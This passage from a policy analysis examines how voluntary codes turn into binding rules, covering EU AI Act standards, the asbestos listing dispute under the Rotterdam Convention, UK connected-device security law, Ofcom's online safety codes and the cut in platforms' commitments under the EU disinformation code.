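The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, which denies firms the presumption of conformity. Its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC that is mostly about precision. They look for clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, reproducible tests, and requirements that apply to the product rather than to the company's competence or resources. The Commission also checks that the standard guarantees the level of protection in the law, but it accepts that it has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that, so it can't insist on a standard that goes further than the Act.

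Rejecting a standard at the end of a long process is a serious setback, so officials try to influence drafts earlier. In written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) said it was much more involved in AI standardisation than is usual. Seven officials observe JTC 21 but have no vote and take no part in drafting. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with, among other things, the level of detail in the technical requirements and how the standards fitted together.

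The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail. The Commission had no plans to do so when it answered the Ombudsman, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Even after a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

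### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first asked for the AI standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard came out that month and the others were still under development. The published standard covers quality management systems for AI providers.

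The standard, EN 18286, was published in the summer of 2026, according to the German data-protection blog Dr. Datenschutz (*ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*). The Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es (*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*) reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October. The citation, which gives the standard its legal effect, came almost three and a half years after the first request and 18 months after the first deadline.

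In May 2026 legislators amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that postpones the duties on high-risk systems and gives the missing standards as one reason. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

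So far, this delay has reduced the demands on firms more than any change in wording that outsiders can document. The Act's high-risk duties did not have to become less strict, because their start date moved instead. For those 16 months, these provisions impose no requirements on listed systems, although firms may prepare early, as the carmakers seem to have done.

Some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies had deliberately prolonged the work to keep it at the international level. No one has shown this, and a committee with dozens of projects, a new subject and a short deadline could easily have been late anyway. But firms that preferred to postpone the duties had little reason to hurry. Smaller companies had more to lose from a delay, since they rely on standards to find out what the law requires.

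### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one, mainly from LinkedIn profiles and posts. It found 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the sample. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. The sample is incomplete, since the Commission put the true membership at over 200. Corporate staff and consultants may well advertise their membership online more often than trade unionists or civil servants, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect such a bias.

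The European Commission responded with different figures, from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent to members in March 2025. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both results could be correct. The questionnaire may have counted consultants as independents, and moving them out of the corporate group in the table would reduce that group's share from 55% to 38%. A consultant may or may not have a corporate client, and members do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent.

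The makeup of national committees matters more than this headcount, because national bodies cast the votes. Industry held more than half of the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees that Corporate Europe Observatory examined. Civil society had 4% in France and two of 89 members in Britain. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the rules require a head of delegation to follow the position agreed at home.

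The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that industry has the technical expertise and will be the main user of the standards. It also funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Each gets between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards, not just AI. They have no vote, but they have some influence on drafting. The small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade unions lead the task group on inclusiveness.

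A corporate majority is more likely to affect the type of requirement than to weaken the standards. In the best-documented dispute, over ISO/IEC 42001, the large companies failed to get the existing text adopted whole. But JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaigners that standards bodies tend to specify processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak's example is a company that follows every prescribed step for detecting bias and still sells a biased system. The first standard to arrive, on quality management, covers the organisation's processes, though the Act itself requires a quality management system.

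### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. These would require publishing affiliations, minutes and working documents, and would make consultants name their clients. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

CEN and CENELEC replied that working documents should not leave the bodies involved in the work and pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They had also done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes must not reveal who else was there, or whom those people work for, without their consent.

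According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission had earlier cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not releasing minutes. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. In its reply to the inquiry, the Commission argued that the ruling doesn't cover drafts or minutes, since a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it. It also argued that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of bodies that sell standards. The Commission had no record of members' affiliations either. Under the expert-group rules, members would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that makes AI systems.

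That objection is reasonable for the conflict-of-interest rule but much weaker for disclosing affiliations, because a company can send an employee to a committee and still tell the public. Anjinho was also dissatisfied with the level of openness. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, she noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest might extend to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

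The European Ombudsman found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, which her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make them more open, and added several suggestions, which do not bind the Commission. She published the request two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

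Secrecy makes it hard to tell erosion from a justified correction. When the NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA, it published its reasons, and outsiders could check them. If JTC 21 drops a requirement, the public sees only a draft without it and cannot tell whether a test proved unreliable or a large company found the requirement expensive. By early October 2026, several weeks before Anjinho's decision, the Commission had proposed reforming the whole standards system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the reform aims for faster work and better representation of smaller companies. These goals may conflict if more participants mean more objections.

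### One country's veto over asbestos

Under CEN's voting rule, a large majority can overrule a few objectors. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, gives every member country a veto over its list. The voluntary procedure it replaced had no such veto.

Two UN agencies, the Environment Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization, started the voluntary procedure, called prior informed consent, in 1989. They told importing countries about chemicals that other governments had banned or severely restricted. Each country decided whether to accept future shipments, and exporting countries were expected to respect its decision. The procedure does not itself ban any chemicals. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it made these duties binding when it entered into force in 2004.

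The convention also made it harder to add a chemical. Under the voluntary procedure, action by a single country could be enough to make a chemical a candidate, and experts from the two agencies then reviewed it. The convention requires notifications from at least two regions and a recommendation from an expert committee, and then all the member countries have to agree.

| Rule | Needed to adopt | Enough to block |
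|---|---|---|
| CEN | 55% of votes and 65% of population | Over 45% of votes, or over 35% of population |
| CENELEC | Simple majority and 71% of weighted votes | Half of votes, or over 29% of weighted votes |
| Rotterdam Convention | Consensus | One country |

Consensus among more than 160 member countries is difficult even for an uncontroversial proposal. If each of 160 countries independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be 0.99 to the power of 160, or about 20%.

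Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The convention already lists the other five forms of asbestos, and its experts have repeatedly found that chrysotile meets the criteria too. Member countries failed to agree on listing it in 2006 and at every regular meeting since. Canada, then a major exporter, was an early opponent. It announced in 2012 that it would stop opposing the listing, but by then Russia, Kazakhstan and Zimbabwe, which all mined chrysotile, had joined the convention and could object themselves. At the latest meeting, in Geneva in spring 2025, governments listed the pesticide carbosulfan and some formulations of the pesticide fenthion, but not chrysotile.

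CEN's voting rule would probably have produced a listing. Even if India, which has objected at some meetings, had joined Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zimbabwe in voting against it, the five countries would have represented less than a quarter of the population of the convention's members. In 2023 several countries proposed a second list to which a three-quarters majority could add chemicals that lacked consensus, but the proposal failed.

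Under the voluntary procedure's rules, the agencies could have listed chrysotile sooner. The procedure already covered crocidolite, or blue asbestos, and several European countries had banned chrysotile by the mid-1990s. But the agencies did not list it in the nine years before governments adopted the convention, so the absence of a veto was clearly not enough to get it listed. A voluntary listing would have left exporters free to ignore an importer's refusal, but it would have warned importing countries about chrysotile, which the binding procedure has not done in the two decades since it took effect. Governments might not have accepted binding duties without a veto over the list, in which case excluding chrysotile was part of what it took to get binding rules for the other chemicals.

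## Which commitments are copied into law: connected devices and online harms

Unlike the governments behind the Rotterdam Convention, British ministers wrote only a small part of their voluntary code for internet-connected household devices into law. They made parts of three of its thirteen guidelines binding and left the other ten voluntary.

### Thirteen guidelines and three requirements

In 2016 malicious software called Mirai spread through home routers and cameras by trying common factory usernames and passwords, such as "admin". That October, attackers used around 100,000 of these devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic, and Twitter, Netflix and PayPal went offline. The British government began a review in December 2016 that led to its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018). IoT stands for "internet of things", meaning everyday objects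 with an internet connection.

ETSI turned the code into a technical specification within four months and into a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard closely follows the code's 13 guidelines. The UK Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and the rules for devices took effect on 29 April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers much more of the code than the UK Act does, and its main duties apply from December 2027.

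| Guideline in the 2018 code | Main verb in the code | UK law | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No default passwords | Shall | Binding | Secure default settings and access control |
| 2. Reporting of security flaws | Shall (contact), should (act on reports) | Publish a contact and response times | Publish a policy and fix flaws without delay |
| 3. Software updates | Both | Publish the support period | Provide updates, normally for at least five years |
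| 4. Secure storage of credentials | Shall | None | Protect stored data |
| 5. Secure communication | Should | None | Protect transmitted data |
| 6. Few openings for attackers | Should | None | Limit openings for attackers |
| 7. Software integrity | Should | None | Protect software from tampering |
| 8. Personal data | Shall | None (data protection law applies) | Process only necessary data |
| 9. Resilience to outages | Should | None | Keep essential functions available |
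| 10. Monitoring for anomalies | Should | None | Record and monitor relevant activity |
| 11. Easy deletion of data | Should | None | Let users erase data securely |
| 12. Easy installation | Should | None | Provide instructions for secure set-up |
| 13. Validation of input | Shall | None | No specific requirement |

The strength of the code's wording did not determine what became law. Ministers left out the guidelines on credentials, personal data and input, although all three also used "shall". The guideline on personal data mostly restated existing law.

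Two of the three guidelines that became law lost much of their content. The guideline on updates covered whether a device could receive them securely, how promptly they arrived and how long they would continue, but the law requires only that the manufacturer publish a minimum support period. As The Independent's *Big tech brands selling customers short on security* points out, a very short period does not breach the law. The code also said companies should act on reported flaws in a timely manner, and gave 90 days as the usual limit. Under the law, a company must tell people when they can expect an acknowledgement and progress updates, but it has no deadline for fixing the flaw.

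The password rule became more precise. *The PSTI Act for Consumer IOT*, a guide from the technology trade association techUK, explains that each password must be unique to the product or chosen by the user. Manufacturers can't generate unique passwords by counting upwards or from public information, and they can use serial numbers only in encrypted form.

A government presentation, *PSTI (Product Security) regime*, classifies the password rule as a technical requirement and the other two as "organisational action". Only the password rule changes the device itself, since a manufacturer can meet the other two by publishing information.

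### Reasons for choosing these three

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, expected the top three guidelines to make the most fundamental difference. It also considered them proportionate to the threat and applicable to every device in scope. The other guidelines might reduce the number of flaws in a device, but the NCSC thought they would achieve little if nobody could easily report the remaining flaws and owners didn't know whether updates were still coming. It gave this view in the official impact assessment, *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), by DCMS, then the ministry responsible for digital policy.

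This argument strongly supports starting with these three guidelines but only weakly supports stopping there, since it implies that the other ten become more useful once the first three are in place. It also fits the full guideline on updates better than the part that became law, because a camera is still insecure after its owner learns that updates have ended.

Several respondents to a 2019 consultation wanted more of the code, or all of it, to be binding. One warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies would pursue only the top three guidelines. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, accepted the three as a baseline in its *Response to the Consultation on the Government's regulatory proposals* but feared that companies would go no further. It suggested borrowing from data protection law, where ignoring a code of practice counts against a firm in enforcement cases.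 This would have given the other ten guidelines some legal weight without making them compulsory.

Ministers answered that the three requirements were only a first stage. DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things* (2020) promised to mandate more "as and when appropriate", and the Act gives ministers the power to do so. Nearly seven years later, the UK government's *Regulations*, its guidance for businesses, still lists the same three. The one amendment it describes, from February 2025, exempted several categories of vehicle, mainly because other rules already cover their security. So far the critics have been right about the law, but it is harder to say whether firms also treat it as a ceiling, because the available surveys mostly cover the three binding topics.

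Ministers also narrowed the law's coverage before it passed. In July 2020 they proposed to include conventional computers, but the UK government's *Government response to the call for views* (2021) exempted desktops, laptops and tablets without a mobile connection until officials had looked further into the effect on business. The exemption still applies, except to computers designed only for children under 14.

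### Whether the code held up the law

The voluntary code probably did little to forestall regulation, because so few manufacturers signed it. By 2021 only three had publicly pledged to follow it, which DCMS treated as 1.8% of the industry. Multiplying the code's 13 guidelines by 1.8% gives a score of 0.23, and a law with three requirements scores higher once 8% of the industry complies.

The government had said it would prefer the market to solve the problem, but it was consulting on legislation within seven months of publishing the code. Industry put up little resistance. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The UK PSTI Act comes into effect*, many manufacturers said in the consultations that they would rather be regulated than compete on security. A firm that pays for security gains little if customers can't tell its products from insecure ones, and a law at least imposes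 the same cost on its rivals.

The law took effect five and a half years after the code, and part of that time was spent developing the formal standard. In 2021 the government said it was time to enforce the standards now that international ones existed. Passing the Act, writing the detailed regulations and giving firms time to adjust took another three years.

DCMS estimated that the law would cost £212 million over ten years and bring benefits of about £7 billion. It assumed that the three requirements would halve the number of cyber crime incidents, which looks optimistic for one technical rule and two publication duties. But if benefits are proportional to the incidents prevented, a 1.5% reduction would cover the cost. The case for the requirements is therefore strong even if the estimate is far too high, and the low cost suggests that the law could have required more.

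### Before and after April 2024

Room for improvement varied widely across the three requirements. The consumer group Which? examined 253 products between October 2019 and January 2021, and about 90% had no default password. Only four (1.6%) came with clear information on how long updates would last. A separate 2020 survey found that 19% of manufacturers had a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw. In its most pessimistic scenario, DCMS assumed that 0.27% of new products met all three requirements. That figure matches the three rates multiplied together, which would be correct only if meeting one requirement made a firm no more likely to meet the others.

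The government's own manufacturer survey, DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), can serve only as a baseline, because its interviews took place between January and March 2024. (DSIT is the science and technology department that took over the policy.)

| Requirement | Already met for all products | Very or quite likely to comply by 29 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | 52% | 85% |
| Contact for reporting flaws | 58% | 85% |
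| Update period | 27% | 88% |

Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers identified took part. Some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply, so actual compliance was probably lower than reported. The researchers also checked the websites of 70 manufacturers and found evidence of a contact for reporting flaws on only about a third.

The manufacturers' predictions also look too optimistic. Which?'s *How long will your smart tech last?* checked 128 brands just after the law took effect and found a compliant update policy for 59%, an unclear one for 18% and no policy for the other 23%. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that SafeShark, a testing company, judged 92 of 124 products non-compliant. These samples differ from DSIT's, and both organisations checked within days of the deadline.

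Still, the rise from 1.6% of products to 59% of brands is large, even allowing for the different units. The law seems to have had its greatest effect on the requirement that firms had most neglected. That requirement was also easy to meet, since a firm can choose its own support period. Which? found that Bosch and Miele promised ten years of support and Beko promised one year on similar appliances. Buyers who know where to look can now compare these periods.

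The longest data series comes from the consultancy Copper Horse, which has counted disclosure policies for the IoT Security Foundation since 2018. Its researchers collect the names of popular device makers from online shops around the world and check each company's website.

| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | Policy also gives response times |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | – |
| 2019 | 13.3% | – |
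| 2020 | 18.9% | – |
| 2021 | 21.6% | – |
| 2022 | 27.1% | – |
| 2023 | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| 2024 | 35.6% | 21.2% |
| 2025 | 40.5% | 27.7% |

At first sight, the law seems to have made no difference. The share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022. If that trend had continued, the share would have been 35.8% in 2024 and 40.2% in 2025, almost exactly what the researchers found.

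Neve and Rogers (2024) explain in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2024* that the fall in 2023 came from expanding the sample from 332 manufacturers to 446, which added many without a policy. Within the larger sample, the share with a policy rose by 11.6 percentage points in the year the law took effect, the biggest annual increase in the series. It then rose by 4.9 points in 2025, close to its earlier pace.

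The response times are better evidence of the law's influence, because British law specifically requires firms to publish them. Among manufacturers with a policy, the share giving response times rose from 39% in 2023 to 60% in 2024 and 68% in 2025. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) also reports new policies that cite the British law by name.

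Copper Horse separately checks the manufacturers of popular devices at large retailers, which allows a rough comparison between countries:

| Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK retailers | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU retailers | 57% | 61% | 77% |
| US retailers | 38% | 45% | 78% |

In the first year the British figure rose by 17 points, compared with 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States, so the law may have added about ten points. The EU and US figures then rose faster than the British one, possibly because companies that write a policy for British customers put it on a website that everyone can read. The researchers also limited the 2025 sample to 15 manufacturers per shop, down from 29 at Walmart, which probably left out obscure brands.

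Compliance is much worse at the cheap end of the market. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, every manufacturer in the 2025 sample had a policy, compared with 60% at Amazon UK. Of the 68 manufacturers new to the worldwide sample that year, 24% had one. Which?'s *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* found that 88% of 282 listings for cameras and doorbells on Amazon, eBay and Temu failed the update requirement just after the law took effect. A published policy can also become inaccessible. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

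The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces the law and can fine a firm up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. OPSS lists its enforcement actions from October 2025 under construction products and general product safety, with no heading for device security. It may have dealt with device makers informally.

Panesar and colleagues also track 48 makers of connected devices for businesses. In 2025, 92% of these makers had a disclosure policy, although the consumer law doesn't apply to business devices. Corporate customers probably check for one before they buy. The government has gone back to the first stage for these devices, and techUK's *Government responds to the Call for Views on Enterprise Connected Device Security* (2026) reports that the government's proposals include another code of practice.

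These counts show that more firms now publish a contact and a date, but they don't measure harm, such as how many cameras criminals take over.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

British law requires a manufacturer to say how long it will provide updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires it to provide them for at least five years, unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. The manufacturer must also sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of their software components and fix new flaws without delay. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

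The Act covers most of the ten guidelines that Britain left voluntary, and it also applies to laptops and software sold on its own. An outside body must assess certain higher-risk products, whereas British manufacturers declare their own compliance. A British firm that exports to the EU will have to meet these rules, and may find it cheaper to sell the same device at home.

However, the Act states many of its requirements in general terms and ties them to the level of risk, so what they mean in practice depends largely on the harmonised standards. The first of these appeared on 18 November 2026, 21 months after the European Commission requested them, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It sets out general principles for managing security from design to the end of a product's life, including any cloud services the product relies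 on. More than 30 standards are being prepared, and those for particular types of product will contain the detailed requirements. Manufacturers have about a year before the main duties apply.

### Interim codes for terrorist content and child abuse

In December 2020 the British government published two voluntary interim codes for online platforms, one on terrorist content and one on child sexual exploitation and abuse. They were meant to apply until Ofcom, the communications regulator, could issue statutory codes. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and Ofcom's codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025, more than four years after the interim codes were published.

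| Problem | Interim codes (2020) | Ofcom's first codes (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Known images of child abuse | Stop users from sharing or finding them | Automated matching, on services that meet risk and size criteria |
| New images of child abuse | Identify and combat them | Removal once the platform knows of them, but no automated detection |
| Grooming | Identify and combat it | Default settings that make it harder for strangers to find and message children |
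| Abuse on livestreams | Identify and combat it | No specific measure |
| Terrorist content | Identify it and prevent users from reaching it | Removal once the platform knows of it, and removal of banned groups' accounts |

The interim codes were broad and mostly described goals. Ofcom's measures are narrower, but a platform can tell much more easily whether it has carried them out. One measure is automated matching, which compares uploads with a database of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Ofcom recommends it for three groups of services: those at high risk with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, those at medium or high risk with more than 7 million, and high-risk file-sharing services of any size. The measure does not apply to private messages, because the Act bars Ofcom's codes from recommending such scanning there.

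The rules therefore became binding and more precise, but they covered fewer activities. They also reached far more services. The Act applies to an estimated 100,000 or more, many of whose operators had probably never heard of the interim codes, and Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Small forums that had done nothing now had to do more, but the statutory code required less of large platforms that already searched for new abuse images and grooming than the voluntary code had recommended.

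### The safe harbour as a limit on effort

Under the Act's safe harbour, Ofcom must treat a platform as complying with a duty if the platform takes the measures that the relevant code recommends for that duty. A platform may choose other measures, but it must then keep a record of them and explain how they meet the duty. The device law has a more limited safe harbour, in which meeting specified parts of recognised standards counts as compliance.

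Campaigners, including the Online Safety Act Network, argue that the safe harbour limits how much platforms will do. Every platform must assess its own risks. If one found that adults were using its livestreams to exploit children, but the code contained no measure on livestreams, it could follow the code, do nothing about the problem and still count as compliant. If it already had protections for livestreams, it could remove them without breaching the duty. Without the safe harbour, it would have to consider whether a regulator or court might find the remaining measures inadequate.

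This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that any platform has removed a protection. Advertisers and laws in other countries also give companies reasons to keep protections. But the domestic legal reason does disappear, and it matters most for companies that care little about their reputation.

Ofcom answered that its first codes were a foundation it would add to. The Act allows it to recommend only measures that are proportionate and technically feasible, and it must describe them in enough detail for platforms to understand what to do. Ofcom said it needed evidence before it could recommend more. That constraint is real, but it leaves a new danger outside the code until Ofcom has gathered evidence, consulted and put an amendment before Parliament.

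In June 2025, three months after the first codes took effect, Ofcom proposed measures to fill several of the gaps, including automated matching for terrorist content, technology to detect new abuse images, and restrictions on livestreams by children. These are close to what the interim codes recommended in 2020. A safe harbour does less damage if the regulator keeps extending the list of measures, and Ofcom moved to do this much faster than the ministers responsible for the device law.

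### The code for AI security

The government has since applied the approach it used for connected devices to artificial intelligence. In January 2025 it published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which, like the device code, has 13 principles. These include staff training, secure design, supply chain protection, testing, updates and the safe disposal of data and models. The code covers attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data, but not most other harms that AI could cause.

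ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, that April, and into a European standard, EN 304 223, about nine months later. The device code had taken 20 months to become a European standard.

The British text already used "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so the standards body did not have to introduce the firmer verb. In a voluntary standard, "shall" binds only firms that claim to follow the standard, and no British law requires developers to follow it.

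The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be secure, but EN 304 223 is not the harmonised standard for that requirement. Following it therefore gives a developer no presumption of conformity, although much of the work may help the developer comply with the Act.

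## What signatories drop when a code becomes auditable: the EU disinformation code

When the EU gave legal weight to its voluntary code on disinformation in 2025, the companies that had signed it chose which promises to carry over and dropped almost a third of them. With the British device code, ministers had decided which parts became law.

### From the first code to the Digital Services Act

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread deliberately, although the EU's code also covers falsehoods shared in good faith. The European Commission initiated the first Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018, and online platforms and advertising associations signed it. Those who monitored the code complained that some promises were vague, that it had no measurable targets and that nobody independent checked companies' claims.

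Signatories agreed on a stricter version in 2022. In *But did they really?*, Mündges and Park (2024) count 44 commitments in it, most of them divided into specific measures, with 128 measures in all. Commitment 27, for example, was to give researchers access to data through an independent body that would vet them. Its four measures were to help develop this body, help pay for it, share data through it and run pilot projects in the meantime. Companies also had to report how much they had paid and how many research projects had received data. Each company chose which measures to subscribe to, and the large platforms reported on them every six months.

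The drafters intended the 2022 code to become part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. Most disinformation is legal, and the DSA gives companies wide discretion over what to do about it.

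In January 2025 the signatories asked for the code to be recognised under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) announced the approval on 13 February, and it took effect on 1 July.

Signing the disinformation code is still voluntary, as it is for the EU's code for general-purpose AI, and signatories can withdraw. But each large platform that signs must now pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it has kept its commitments. If the auditor finds a failure, the platform has a month to respond to its recommendations and report to the Commission.

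The code also became a benchmark for the legal duty to reduce risks. The Commission may treat full adherence as an appropriate measure against disinformation, while a platform that refuses to take part has to explain how else it will deal with the problem. A company that breaches the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. However, *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, points out that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance, so it offers less protection than a harmonised standard. If signatories systematically break the code, the Act's article on codes only lets the Commission and national regulators invite them to take action.

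These rules give companies a reason to promise less. The audit of the code covers only the commitments a company has made, so the company can't fail on a measure it has dropped. The general duty to reduce risks still applies, but it is much vaguer than the commitments.

### Counting the dropped measures

Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group that has itself signed the code, compared the measures the platforms subscribed to in 2022 with those in the documents they filed in January 2025. The slides in Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* give these totals:

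| Section of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Research access | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Scrutiny of ad placements | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools and information for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Transparency centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
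| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
| All sections | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The last three sections are about running the code. Subscriptions to the other six, which deal with disinformation itself, fell 44%, from 490 to 273. By 2025 more than half of all subscriptions were to administrative measures such as filing reports and attending meetings.

The count covers eleven services belonging to Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, and weights every subscription equally. A promise to take part in the task force counts as much as a promise to use fact-checkers' work, and Messenger counts as much as Facebook. Because Meta has four services in the count and TikTok has one, a decision by Meta can change the total four times as much as one by TikTok.

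The slides also list 23 monitoring measures for Google Advertising in 2022, although that section has only 13. The longer brief, Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, gives lower figures for a few services. Its figures add up to a fall from 845 to 581, which is still 31%. On those figures, Microsoft's subscriptions fell by 55%, TikTok's by 37%, Google's by 28% and Meta's by 13%.

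### Why the platforms withdrew

LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, came closest to giving the audit as its reason. It cited "auditing challenges" when it dropped several measures for users, and said that terms such as "media literacy" were too open to interpretation. Democracy Reporting International finds this unconvincing, because the code is more specific than the DSA and so should be easier to audit. But a company may prefer the DSA's vaguer duties because they are harder to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a company kept a promise to report how many people used a media literacy tool, but it is much easier to argue about whether its measures against election risks are "reasonable".

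Audits alone do not seem to explain why platforms dropped commitments under the disinformation code. In the same month, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and others committed to a code on illegal hate speech, which also became auditable under the DSA. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments under European Code of Practice* calls the contrast paradoxical. It makes more sense if companies care about how much a promise adds to what the law already requires. The DSA already has rules on handling illegal content but no specific duty to work with fact-checkers.

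American politics probably mattered too, but it doesn't explain the pattern of withdrawals very well. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Two weeks later, just as a new US administration that many expected to oppose EU digital rules was taking office, the Commission published the platforms' reduced commitments. Yet Meta cut its commitments the least. Facebook and Instagram each kept nine of their eleven fact-checking measures, while Google and Microsoft dropped all of theirs, about 40 of the 47 withdrawn. Those two companies may also have been responding to Washington, but they gave other reasons.

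Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for Search and YouTube, and that users had other ways to judge accuracy, which it did not list in the document. LinkedIn said the measures were out of proportion to its risks. However, in its own 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated the risk from election misinformation as high and named work with external fact-checkers as one of its responses. LinkedIn may therefore have kept working with fact-checkers after dropping its promise to do so, in which case outsiders mainly lost a way to check that work.

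Meta's decisions could still affect the others. TikTok kept some fact-checking measures only on condition that similar services did the same. Meta warned that it might reconsider its own measures once it introduced Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections, in the EU. One company's exit could lead to another's, as in the model of an AI race where committed developers take precautions only alongside others who have committed. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported in September that Meta had begun testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It also cited an analysis that found notes on 3% of flagged Instagram posts, compared with 20.5% on X.

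X had already shown that a large platform could leave the code when it withdrew in May 2023, while still called Twitter. The count therefore excludes it. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December, partly over its measures against information manipulation. But when the other platforms filed their new commitments, 20 months after X left, it had not been fined under the DSA. Its first DSA fine, €120 million in December 2025, concerned advertising transparency and misleading verification badges.

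The fall in political advertising measures has a simpler explanation. A separate EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political ads was due to apply from October 2025, and Google had announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying such ads in the EU. TikTok already banned them. Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped 24 measures, together 48 of the 58 lost. TikTok's promises had covered little, since it had already cited its ban in 2023 to opt out of most of the section. However, Democracy Reporting International found that political actors got around the ban during Romania's elections. TikTok said it would try to keep publishing enforcement figures.

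Binding law also replaced part of the section on research. All the platforms abandoned commitment 27, on an independent vetting body. The commitment had four measures and was relevant to seven services, so it could account for up to 28 of the 43 measures lost. The DSA gives vetted researchers a legal right to request data, and the Commission adopted detailed rules for this in July 2025. However, the code's reports were the only public source of figures on how many data requests platforms approved under another part of the DSA.

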